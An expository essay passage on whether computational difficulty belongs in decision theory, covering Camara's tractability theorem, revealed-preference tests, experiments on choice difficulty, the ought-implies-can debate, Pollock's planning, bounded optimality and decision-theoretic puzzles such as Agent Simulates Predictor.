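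For the greedy chooser, the smallest advantage in an early decision outweighs any advantage in a later one. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires roughly that a small enough change in the odds never reverses a clear preference. The chooser can improve further by also working out what a rational and tractable rule would choose, then taking the better of the two combinations. Which procedure gives the better combination depends on the menu, so the chooser may take *x* over *y* from one menu and *y* over *x* from another. An observer would call that inconsistent, but on every menu the chooser does at least as well as with either procedure alone.

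This result assumes that satisfiability has no polynomial-time solution, even with hints of polynomial length. The proof covers objectives that are symmetric, increase with every payment, have diminishing returns and grow sufficiently more slowly than total income, as the square root does. It also assumes that the person faces menus of every size, including awkward ones, and it measures success by the fraction guaranteed on the worst menu. Camara recognises that worst cases may be the wrong focus. He imagines an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest. Someone who stops it after a minute, and settles for a worse option if it has not finished, will nearly always choose perfectly. He suggests that this might deserve to count as rational.

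Camara compares the greedy chooser with the consistent one by the expected utility each achieves, so the theorem assumes that high expected utility is the goal and is not an argument against it. It shows that a computationally limited person who pursues this goal well may make choices that do not exactly maximise any continuous utility function. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs can likewise make choices that look like mistakes.

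### What a record of purchases can show

Economists rarely know a consumer's utility function and have to infer it from what the consumer buys. In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta describe the standard test of rationality. If a consumer buys one basket when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they prefer the basket they bought. A rational consumer's revealed preferences never form a cycle.

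Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and a customer buys one coffee and two teas for $5, when two coffees and one tea would have cost $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and the customer buys two coffees and one tea for $5, when one coffee and two teas would have cost $4. Each basket is revealed as preferred to the other, so the customer fails the test. If the customer had bought the cheaper basket each week, the purchases would not have revealed a preference between the two, because the other basket cost more than the customer spent.

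Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, asked whether this test changes if the consumer's utility function must also be easy to maximise. They proved that it does not, because any set of purchases that fits some utility function also fits one that a consumer can maximise in strongly polynomial time, a demanding form of polynomial time in which the number of arithmetical steps does not depend on the size of the numbers. Their article *Complexity and economics* (2011) adds that this function is easy to maximise within every budget, including those not in the record.

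If the revealed preferences contain no circle, a utility function that is easy to maximise can fit the data. The economist ranks the recorded baskets so that each one is above every other recorded basket the consumer could have afforded when buying it. The utility of any basket is then the rank of the highest-ranked recorded basket it contains. To maximise this function within a budget, the consumer goes through the records and buys the highest-ranked basket they can afford. This reproduces every recorded purchase, and with 1,000 records it takes 1,000 checks.

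This result is compatible with Camara's finding that tractability rules out most utility functions, because the two start from different kinds of evidence. Echenique and colleagues start from a finite list of purchases, which a program can always store, whereas Camara starts from a rule that covers every menu, including every pair of lotteries. Choices between all such pairs determine everything about the utility function except its zero point and unit, so nobody can replace a hard function with an easier one that fits equally well.

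The consumer in Gilboa and colleagues' paper must maximise a given formula, whereas the economist in the purchase test may choose any formula that fits the purchases.

Camara's theorem can still matter to someone with finite data. Suppose an economist watches an investor choose between pairs of lotteries and finds that every choice fits a utility function equal to the square root of total income. None of these choices is hard to compute. But if the economist then predicts that the investor will maximise this function on menus of every size, the prediction must fail on some menu unless P equals NP. The theorem does not show which menus those are, or whether the investor will ever face one.

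### Hard to choose or hard to test

The economist has to check a theory against data, and this can be easy when the consumer's choice is hard, or the reverse. Checking whether 1,000 purchases reveal circular preferences takes about a million comparisons of baskets and a quick search, however hard it was for the consumer to choose the baskets.

He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, study a newer test, which Seror designed for surveys and applied to the political preferences of French respondents. Each person answers the same questions in several rounds, with a different constraint in each round on which combinations of answers they can give. The test checks whether a single utility function, highest at one ideal set of answers (the peak), can explain the person's answers in every round.

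To run the test, the economist needs to know which side of each round's constraint the peak is on. For *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ possible patterns. He and Hu prove that for a survey of *m* questions, at most 2(*m* + 1)*n* of these patterns can matter when the peak differs from every recorded answer. With 10 questions and 20 rounds, that reduces about a million patterns to at most 440. Peaks that match a recorded answer add only one check per answer, so the whole test runs in polynomial time.

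Real respondents make mistakes, so an economist may prefer to know how closely a person's answers fit. A common measure is the largest share of rounds that a single peak and utility function can explain. He and Hu prove that computing this share is NP-hard. The economist can quickly tell that a respondent's answers do not all fit, but may be unable to tell whether two rounds or ten are responsible. For ordinary purchases, Boodaghians and Vetta found that the corresponding problem is easy with two goods and NP-complete with three.

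Even so, a respondent with a clear ideal may have answered every round of the survey without effort. Structure that helps people choose can even make their choices harder for an economist to test. He and Hu note that it is NP-complete to test whether purchases fit a separable utility function, in a weaker sense of "separable" than Camara's. Influential models of people with limited abilities are also computationally hard, according to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou 2026), which uses constraint programming, a general method for searching large sets of possibilities, to work out what the models imply.

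### Do people choose worse when the problem is harder?

In *Computational Complexity and Human Decision-Making*, Bossaerts and Murawski (2017) review the evidence and conclude that computational complexity affects human decisions. They propose using complexity theory to define and measure a decision's difficulty. They also argue that most existing models of decision-making, including models of how people monitor their own thinking, are intractable, so no brain could carry out the required computations.

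Hardness results concern whole families of problems, but people in a laboratory solve one small case at a time. An experimenter therefore needs a measure of difficulty for individual cases, such as how far a simple rule falls short of the best solution or how many steps a standard algorithm takes.

There is also a good deal of evidence that people bracket their choices. Camara cites studies of taxi drivers, eBay bidders and households that receive food stamps. He also cites Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, who showed in 2009 that people who care about total income and bracket narrowly will sometimes choose one combination of options when another available combination gives a better chance of reaching every level of income. The only exception is people whose risk aversion takes a particular form that does not vary with wealth. In their experiments, many people made such choices.

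This fits Camara's theorem but supports it only weakly. A menu with two decisions and two options each has four combinations, and the theorem doesn't restrict what anyone does with a menu that small. People may carry over a habit they need for larger problems. They may also bracket because of how a question is framed, or to keep themselves from overspending, and Camara cites experiments on both explanations as well as on complexity.

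Other researchers look for difficulty in inconsistent choices. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one is at least nearly as good as the other in every respect, and that harder comparisons lead to systematic mistakes. This is closer to the difficulty of choosing between a well-paid job far away and a badly paid one nearby than to computational complexity in the technical sense, since there are only two options and the size of the problem doesn't grow.

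*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment on snacks to show why the difficulty of a choice is hard to measure. Participants chose a KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and a KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent of the time. If they all had the same tastes and chose more consistently as the difference in value grew, the last figure should have been at least 84 per cent. The difficulty of comparing chocolate with fruit could explain the lower figure, but so could a mix of four groups with different tastes who find every choice easy.

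| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Of these people, 84 per cent (58 + 23 + 3) rank the KitKat above M&M's, and 61 per cent (58 + 3) rank it above fruit snacks.

Differences in taste cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose 90 per cent of choices favour A over B, 90 per cent favour B over C, and only 60 per cent favour A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at most 10 per cent could rank B above A and at most 10 per cent could rank C above B, so at least 80 per cent would rank A above C. Si proves that the pattern remains impossible if each person chooses with some randomness that depends only on differences in value. To explain it, some comparisons must be harder than others.

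Si built a statistical test on this distinction and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both cases, differences between people were enough to explain the inconsistencies. They also explained them better than difficulty did, fitting more of the actual data while ruling out more randomly generated patterns. The finding shows that combining data from many people can make comparisons look difficult when they aren't, though some comparisons may still be difficult. Repeated choices by the same person would distinguish the two explanations more directly, but researchers seldom have enough of them.

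The distinction matters for giving advice. If the four groups in the table are real, everyone got the snack they preferred and nobody needs help. If chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, some people left with a snack they liked less, and a clearer presentation might have helped them. Identifying a mistake from someone's choices requires an assumption about what they wanted. In a knapsack task, the experimenter can pay participants the value of their bundle, which makes it reasonable to assume they want the most valuable one, and then measure any shortfall.

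Even when experimenters can measure people's mistakes, they learn only how well people do, not whether a standard people cannot meet still applies to them. The evidence is more useful for choosing between methods people can follow. In the lottery with 102 balls, a person who brackets narrowly and one who proceeds greedily both finish quickly, but the greedy one does five times as well by a measure both accept.

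## Is computational difficulty part of decision theory or a matter for computer science?

On one view of rational choice, decision theory defines the best act, and computer science studies how to find it. A standard may be correct even if nobody can meet it. Factoring is similar, because arithmetic determines what a number's factors are, while computer science studies how to find them. The number 8,051 had the factors 83 and 97 before anyone did the division, and a composite number of 500 digits has equally definite factors even if nobody ever finds them.

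### Defining the best act first

Soares and Fallenstein, who want to build reliable machines, argue that a definition of the best decision should come before any method of searching for it. They want a precise procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns the best available decision. They grant that nobody could run this procedure, but they argue that writing it down would show a full understanding of the problem. In their view, someone who can't define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to design rules of thumb for approximating it.

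Applying the definition means listing the acts and taking the one with the highest expected utility. But a deterministic program will take only one act, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein show how a wrong answer can be expensive. In their example, a program that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then demands $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the demand.

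If the program follows evidential decision theory, it treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It calculates an expected loss of $100 million from paying and $150 million from refusing, so it pays. A program that always refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, which costs it 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average. A program that always pays has the same losses from scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6 per cent of cases, for an average loss of $100.2 million. If paying is a mistake, as Soares and Fallenstein believe, a faster computer would not correct it, because the program needs a better definition of the best act.

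Moral philosophers have defended a similar division of labour. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics objected that nobody could apply the theory. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that separate the two "indirect utilitarianism". Their proponents can judge acts by their consequences and still advise people to decide by simpler rules.

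The analogy is imperfect because a choice can be right without being rational. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two drugs is much more likely to work, but decides by tossing a coin and gives the other, which happens to cure the patient. The doctor gave the right drug but chose badly. Decision theory evaluates the choice, and it uses probabilities because choosers don't know which state they are in. If its standard were the act with the best actual result, it would not need probabilities.

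Decision theorists therefore already adjust their standard to people's ignorance of coins and illnesses. Those who want to leave computation out have to explain why ignorance of a digit of π is different. They can point out that someone betting on the digit already has all the information that determines it, whereas someone betting on a hidden coin lacks a fact. But this information is of little use to a bettor who would need longer than the age of the universe to work out the digit. They can also say that the probability axioms give a clear account of ignorance about coins but not about digits. That is a reason for caution, although logical inductors show that an account of ignorance about digits is possible.

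### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Aaronson begins his essay with a remark by Alan Turing, who thought philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing called this assumption very useful but false. Aaronson adds that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable in principle, so the question is which ones they can solve efficiently. He counts an article by Christopher Cherniak among the closest in spirit to his own. Cherniak held that a rational person has to draw only some of the inferences that follow from their beliefs.

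These observations show that people fall short of the ideal. Concluding that the ideal is mistaken requires another premise, usually the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* calls this a bridge principle because it lets facts about people's limits constrain what they ought to do. Shaffer's *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (2009) uses it to argue that decision theory can't require people to act on information they are unable to provide. His argument concerns knowledge of causal laws, but the same reasoning would apply to knowledge of a remote digit of π.

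Moral philosophers have tested the principle on a similar case. Objective consequentialism holds that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that people usually cannot do this. She compares it to playing chess against the world champion Anatoly Karpov. Some sequence of moves would defeat him, and she is able to make each of those moves, but she still cannot win. As Andrić (2016) summarises the argument, sometimes you can't do what will have the best consequences because you don't know what it is. Similarly, a bettor can say any of the ten digits but may be unable to name the right one.

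Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, replies that if there is a sense in which people cannot produce the best consequences, the theory does not require them to do so in that sense. In the bet, the ideal theory requires the bettor to say "seven", which is easy, but not to have a reliable way of finding the digit. Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, rejects any general appeal to the principle that ought implies can, arguing that the meaning of "ought" depends on context and that the principle is false in many contexts.

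Hardness is a property of families of questions, so no hardness theorem shows that it is impossible to give the right answer about a single digit. But there may be no program that can print the right digit for every place in the time allowed. "Ought implies can" therefore gives a computational reason to reject a rule that requires a chooser to find the best act in every case, but not to reject a verdict about one act.

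### How much may a principle demand?

Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, proposes two requirements for principles that bind rational people. The tractability requirement is that such a principle must have a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that P differs from NP. The guidance requirement is that it must do more than define the best option and tell people to choose it. He thinks a principle fails the guidance requirement if following it means solving satisfiability, because he assumes that this takes close to a brute-force search in the worst case.

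He illustrates the problem with a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. Each bet costs $10. One pays $25 if a certain event happens, and the other pays $25 if it doesn't. A cautious person with no idea how likely the event is might refuse either bet on its own. But the two together cost $20 and always pay $25, so it would be irrational to refuse both.

The same kind of offer can hide a logic puzzle. In the party puzzle, suppose somebody sells three tickets for $1 each.

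| Ticket | Pays $4 if |
|---|---|
| 1 | Paula and Quentin both stayed away |
| 2 | Paula came and Rosa stayed away |
| 3 | Quentin and Rosa both came |

Each ticket wins if the guest list breaks one of the clues. Buying all three costs $3 and makes at least $1 unless the list satisfies every clue. Two of the eight possible lists do, so a person who will accept no risk of loss should refuse. With hundreds of guests and three statements in each clue, checking whether the profit is certain requires finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. Lingamneni concludes that no principle that is easy to follow can identify every sure profit of this kind.

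In the end he relaxes both requirements. He suggests that a rational person should use the best available methods for a reasonable time, take the best option if they find it, and otherwise settle for a good approximation. People with better methods or faster computers therefore have stricter obligations. He thinks there is no exact size at which a puzzle becomes too large for a rational person to be required to solve it, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap.

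The philosopher Isaac Levi held that everyone is bound by the ideal and should get as close to it as possible through education, therapy and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni replies that people can write down in minutes problems that no device could be sure to solve before the end of the universe, so the ideal is "not merely unachievable, it is also unapproachable". Lingamneni's claim is true of some problems but not all. A shopper choosing among 100 items can get within 1 per cent of the best bundle in a fraction of a second. Liu's doctor, however, has no fast way to guarantee more than 60 per cent of the best result after every signal.

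The guidance requirement is harder to defend, because some exponential-time methods are much more useful than others. Lingamneni cites a method for puzzles with three statements per clue that takes roughly (4/3)ⁿ steps for *n* guests. Ignoring smaller factors, 100 guests would require about 3 × 10¹² steps, or about an hour at a billion steps a second. Trying every guest list at that speed would take 4 × 10¹³ years. Lingamneni regards the faster method as brute force on a smaller problem. That describes how the running time grows, but the method still gives useful guidance to someone with 100 guests.

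He also doubts that people can weigh the effort of thinking as Hacking suggested, because they often can't tell how long a calculation will take. But he mentions that a puzzle's ratio of clues to guests sometimes helps them judge. For randomly generated puzzles, ordinary methods are usually fast unless there are about 4.26 clues per guest. Well below that ratio, these methods usually find a solution quickly, and well above it they usually show quickly that there is none. A person can count the clues and guests before deciding whether to begin.

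### Good plans without a best one

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues that a theory of rational action is about how a real agent should decide what to do, so a theory that requires the impossible cannot be correct. He also argues that in realistic situations there is usually no best plan to find.

One of his examples is an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the robot's battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but a plan for office 2 that includes another useful task may beat that. No plan is better than all its rivals as long as plans can be extended.

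A plan that covers the rest of the robot's existence cannot be extended. Savage considered using such plans but rejected the idea because the world is too complex. Pollock points out that an agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no features has to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By comparison, he puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at about 10⁷⁸.

Pollock proposes instead that an agent combine all its current plans into a master plan and keep improving it. A change, which may involve several plans at once, is rational if it raises the master plan's expected utility. For example, an agent that plans to carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver in one truckload may realise that this could damage the truck. It should then replace that plan with two others, one for each metal. Pollock calls this method locally global planning.

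Pollock's approach resembles Herbert Simon's satisficing, which is to set a threshold and accept an option that meets it. But a satisficer keeps that option, whereas Pollock's agent replaces it when it finds a better one. The search never has to end, because the agent can act at any time on the best plan it has found so far.

The robot example is not really about computational difficulty. A robot with unlimited computing power would face the same endless series of rivals if it compared partial plans, and it could avoid them by comparing complete ones. Limited computing matters only for the estimate of 10⁹⁰ situations, which shows that nobody can write out the best complete plan one situation at a time, though such a plan may still exist.

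Pollock's rule can also be hard to follow. To tell whether a change improves the master plan, an agent must compare expected utilities, and calculating these can require NP-hard probabilistic inference. Pollock acknowledges that the calculation may involve very many scenarios, but does not try to solve that problem in the paper. An agent could use rough estimates, but Pollock's rule does not specify how good they need to be. By his own test, a theory that requires exact comparisons would be incorrect for many real agents.

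### What minds can compute

Psychologists have a different reason to reject intractable theories, which van Rooij's *Tractable cognition* presents as the tractable cognition thesis. Minds are physical systems with limited time and space, so a theory of what a mind computes has to describe something tractable. Psychologists often take "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time.

Van Rooij (2008) argues that the polynomial-time version may be too strict and exclude true theories. Her alternative allows the number of steps to grow exponentially if that growth depends only on some quantity that stays small. For example, if a task has 1,000 items but only ten interact, a method that takes 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps needs about a million, whereas one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would be hopeless. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases that fit her version but not the polynomial-time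 one. It also reports a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the ones in the higher complexity classes.

The thesis is about what people do, so someone who thinks decision theory only sets a standard can accept it. It conflicts with an intractable standard only if we also assume that people are never required to do what they cannot do. Simple rules of thumb seem to meet that condition, because people can follow them, sometimes with very accurate results. But *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that a computational problem threatens this attempt to base rationality on such rules.

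In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories that make thinking easy by assuming that evolution has equipped people with suitable methods. They argue that this moves the intractability to evolution without removing it.

### From acts to programs

A third position is that computation matters, but that we should look for the program that would produce the best results on a given machine instead of judging acts one at a time. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is an example. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) discusses a parallel idea in ethics, applying the test of utility to people's motives instead of their acts. Someone with the most useful motives may sometimes perform an act that is not the most useful, just as the best program for naming digits of π will guess some wrong.

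This position has a good answer to "ought implies can". If the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of those is best, so the agent can meet the standard by running it, whatever the agent's limits.

The designer may still be unable to find that program. Those who separate standards from procedures can point out that "the best program" is itself a standard, defined without regard to how hard it is to find. On their view, this third position is a version of their own, applied to programs. The difference is that a program's running time now affects its value.

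Judging programs instead of acts can also change a verdict when there is almost nothing to compute. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. A designer should write "cooperate", but according to causal decision theory the program should defect once it is running. A causal theorist can accept both verdicts, as with FairBot. Judging programs therefore does more than account for computational difficulty, because it also favours one side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

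### An argument about time limits

The question of whether computational difficulty belongs to decision theory or computer science came up in 2012 on the online forum LessWrong. The pseudonymous writer orthonormal (2012) had published a primer on decision theory, *Decision Theories*. Its sequel, "A Semi-Formal Analysis", considered programs that play games against each other and noted that, because of the halting problem, no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program.

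A commenter objected that this had nothing to do with real contests. To score a program, the organisers have to know what it does, so every program must stop within a fixed number of steps. In the commenter's view, unlimited computing power only added confusing infinities. The author replied that the programs in the post already had limits. They could answer "unknown", and the first example of the problem searched only proofs shorter than some fixed length.

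That problem was the self-fulfilling proof that rule 1 of Slepnev's agent guards against. A limit on the length of proofs does not rule it out, because the misleading proof may be short. The commenter was right that a time limit removes undecidability, but the problem did not depend on undecidability.

The commenter then proposed that, instead of analysing its own code, a program should replace every copy of that code with a symbol, try each possible act in place of the symbol, and compare the payoffs. The author agreed that this was a good way to avoid the problem, but said that such a program was already following a different decision theory, in the same family as causal decision theory. An objection about running time had led to a proposal about what "would happen" if a program acted differently, and Soares and Fallenstein consider this the central question for the theory.

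Time limits can also create strategic problems. Another commenter imagined a contest with ten seconds for each move. An opponent could make its program take the full ten seconds to run, leaving its rivals enough time to simulate it or to work out their own move, but not both. The author answered that such an opponent would lose any chance of cooperation, because a program that can't deduce anything about its opponent in time will defect. Programs in that game therefore benefit from being easy to predict within the time limit.

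### Three cases compared

The three positions can be tested on examples from earlier in the discussion.

| Case | Result with little or no computing | Result with enough computing |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a remote digit of π for $100 | $10 on average, by guessing | $100, less the cost of computing |
| A shopper with a budget of 10 | 30, by a rule of thumb | 40, the best bundle |
| Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) | $1,000,000, by always taking one box | $1,000, by running the predictor |

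If the digit of π is 7, saying "seven" wins $100 and every other answer wins nothing, however hard the digit is to compute. The ideal theory therefore ranks the answers correctly. Including the cost of computing in the payoffs does not change this, since the best act is then to say "seven" without computing anything, which a bettor who doesn't know the digit can do only by luck. Difficulty does change which plan is best for that bettor, who should guess if computing costs more than $90. The ideal theory cannot explain why, because it gives the right digit a probability of 1 from the start.

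The shopper's case suits the separation of standards from procedures much better. The best bundle is the same for everybody with the same budget and values, and its value does not depend on how anyone finds it. Defining the best bundle is useful even to people who will never find it, because a proof that a fast method loses at most 1 per cent needs that definition for comparison.

Difficulty affects only how long the shopper should look. Lingamneni makes the same point about a travelling salesman. It would be irrational for him to take an absurd route, such as always going next to the most distant unvisited city. But he need not take the shortest route if finding it would take so long that he would lose business.

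Pollock's rule permits the right choice here too but gives little help in finding it. Suppose the shopper has chosen item A. Replacing it with either of the others lowers the value from 30 to 20, so the shopper can improve only by exchanging A for both of them. The number of such exchanges grows quickly with the number of items, so finding an improvement can be as hard as the original problem.

In ASP, the agent with more computing power ends up with less money. In the other two cases, it makes sense to treat an agent with free and unlimited computing as the ideal and try to approximate it. In ASP, a closer approximation can cost the agent $999,000, so designers cannot assume that it will earn more.

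Causal decision theorists can reply that the best act has not changed, since every agent would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On this view, difficulty affects only which agents find a full box. Someone who judges policies will answer that the agent made its mistake earlier, when it ran the predictor before settling on a policy. Both accept that the agent's computing power affects how much money it can get, so a complete description of the problem must specify that power.

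Soares and Fallenstein give a simpler example of the same thing. Suppose an agent may overheat, and some of its acts take more computation than others. Causal decision theory usually represents an act as a single event with no parts, so it may leave out the heat produced in choosing. We can fix this by including the heat among the act's consequences, and we can treat the predictor's response in ASP similarly. Decision theory then treats computation like any other activity that affects the world. But the theory still has to rank the agent's computations as well as its final acts, and it can't leave that ranking entirely to computer science.

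### What is the theory for?

Some of the disagreement arises because people use decision theory to do several things: judge acts, guide choosers, describe behaviour and design machines. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no version of the theory can guide, evaluate and explain choices at once. The reviewer finds most of his case convincing.

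Tractability matters when decision theory is used to describe people. If a theory says that people follow a certain choice rule in every case, and no brain could carry out that rule, the theory is false. The theory is still false if it says only that people act *as if* they followed the rule, because anyone who made every choice the rule requires would be solving a computationally hard problem, whatever was going on in their head. Someone who regards expected utility as a standard can accept all this, because a description of how people choose doesn't determine how they should choose.

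The designer of a machine needs to know both what counts as a good result and how quickly a program can reach it. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the tractable cognition thesis to this task. Nobody in the dispute needs to object to this unless other agents react to how the machine computes. In that case, as in ASP, the designer cannot first choose the ideal behaviour and then look for the closest program that runs fast enough.

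If we judge an act by comparing its result with the results of the alternatives, the definition of the best act can ignore difficulty in the first two cases. The bettor who said "four" gave the wrong answer, and the shopper who bought A missed a better bundle. But people also judge how well someone chose, which usually means asking what the person should have done with the knowledge and time they had. Bermúdez draws the related conclusion that decision theory's roles depend on one another too closely for it to perform one of them alone.

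The dispute is therefore hardest to dissolve when the theory is supposed to guide a chooser. A defender of the ideal theory can leave that guidance to a separate theory of deliberation, and it may not matter whether one calls that theory decision theory. But the theory of deliberation needs principles that the ideal theory does not provide, such as how confident to be about a digit one has not computed and when to stop computing. These principles have to refer to how much work an answer would take. Otherwise they could not distinguish a careless mistake about a row of sixteen ones from an excusable mistake about a remote digit of π.
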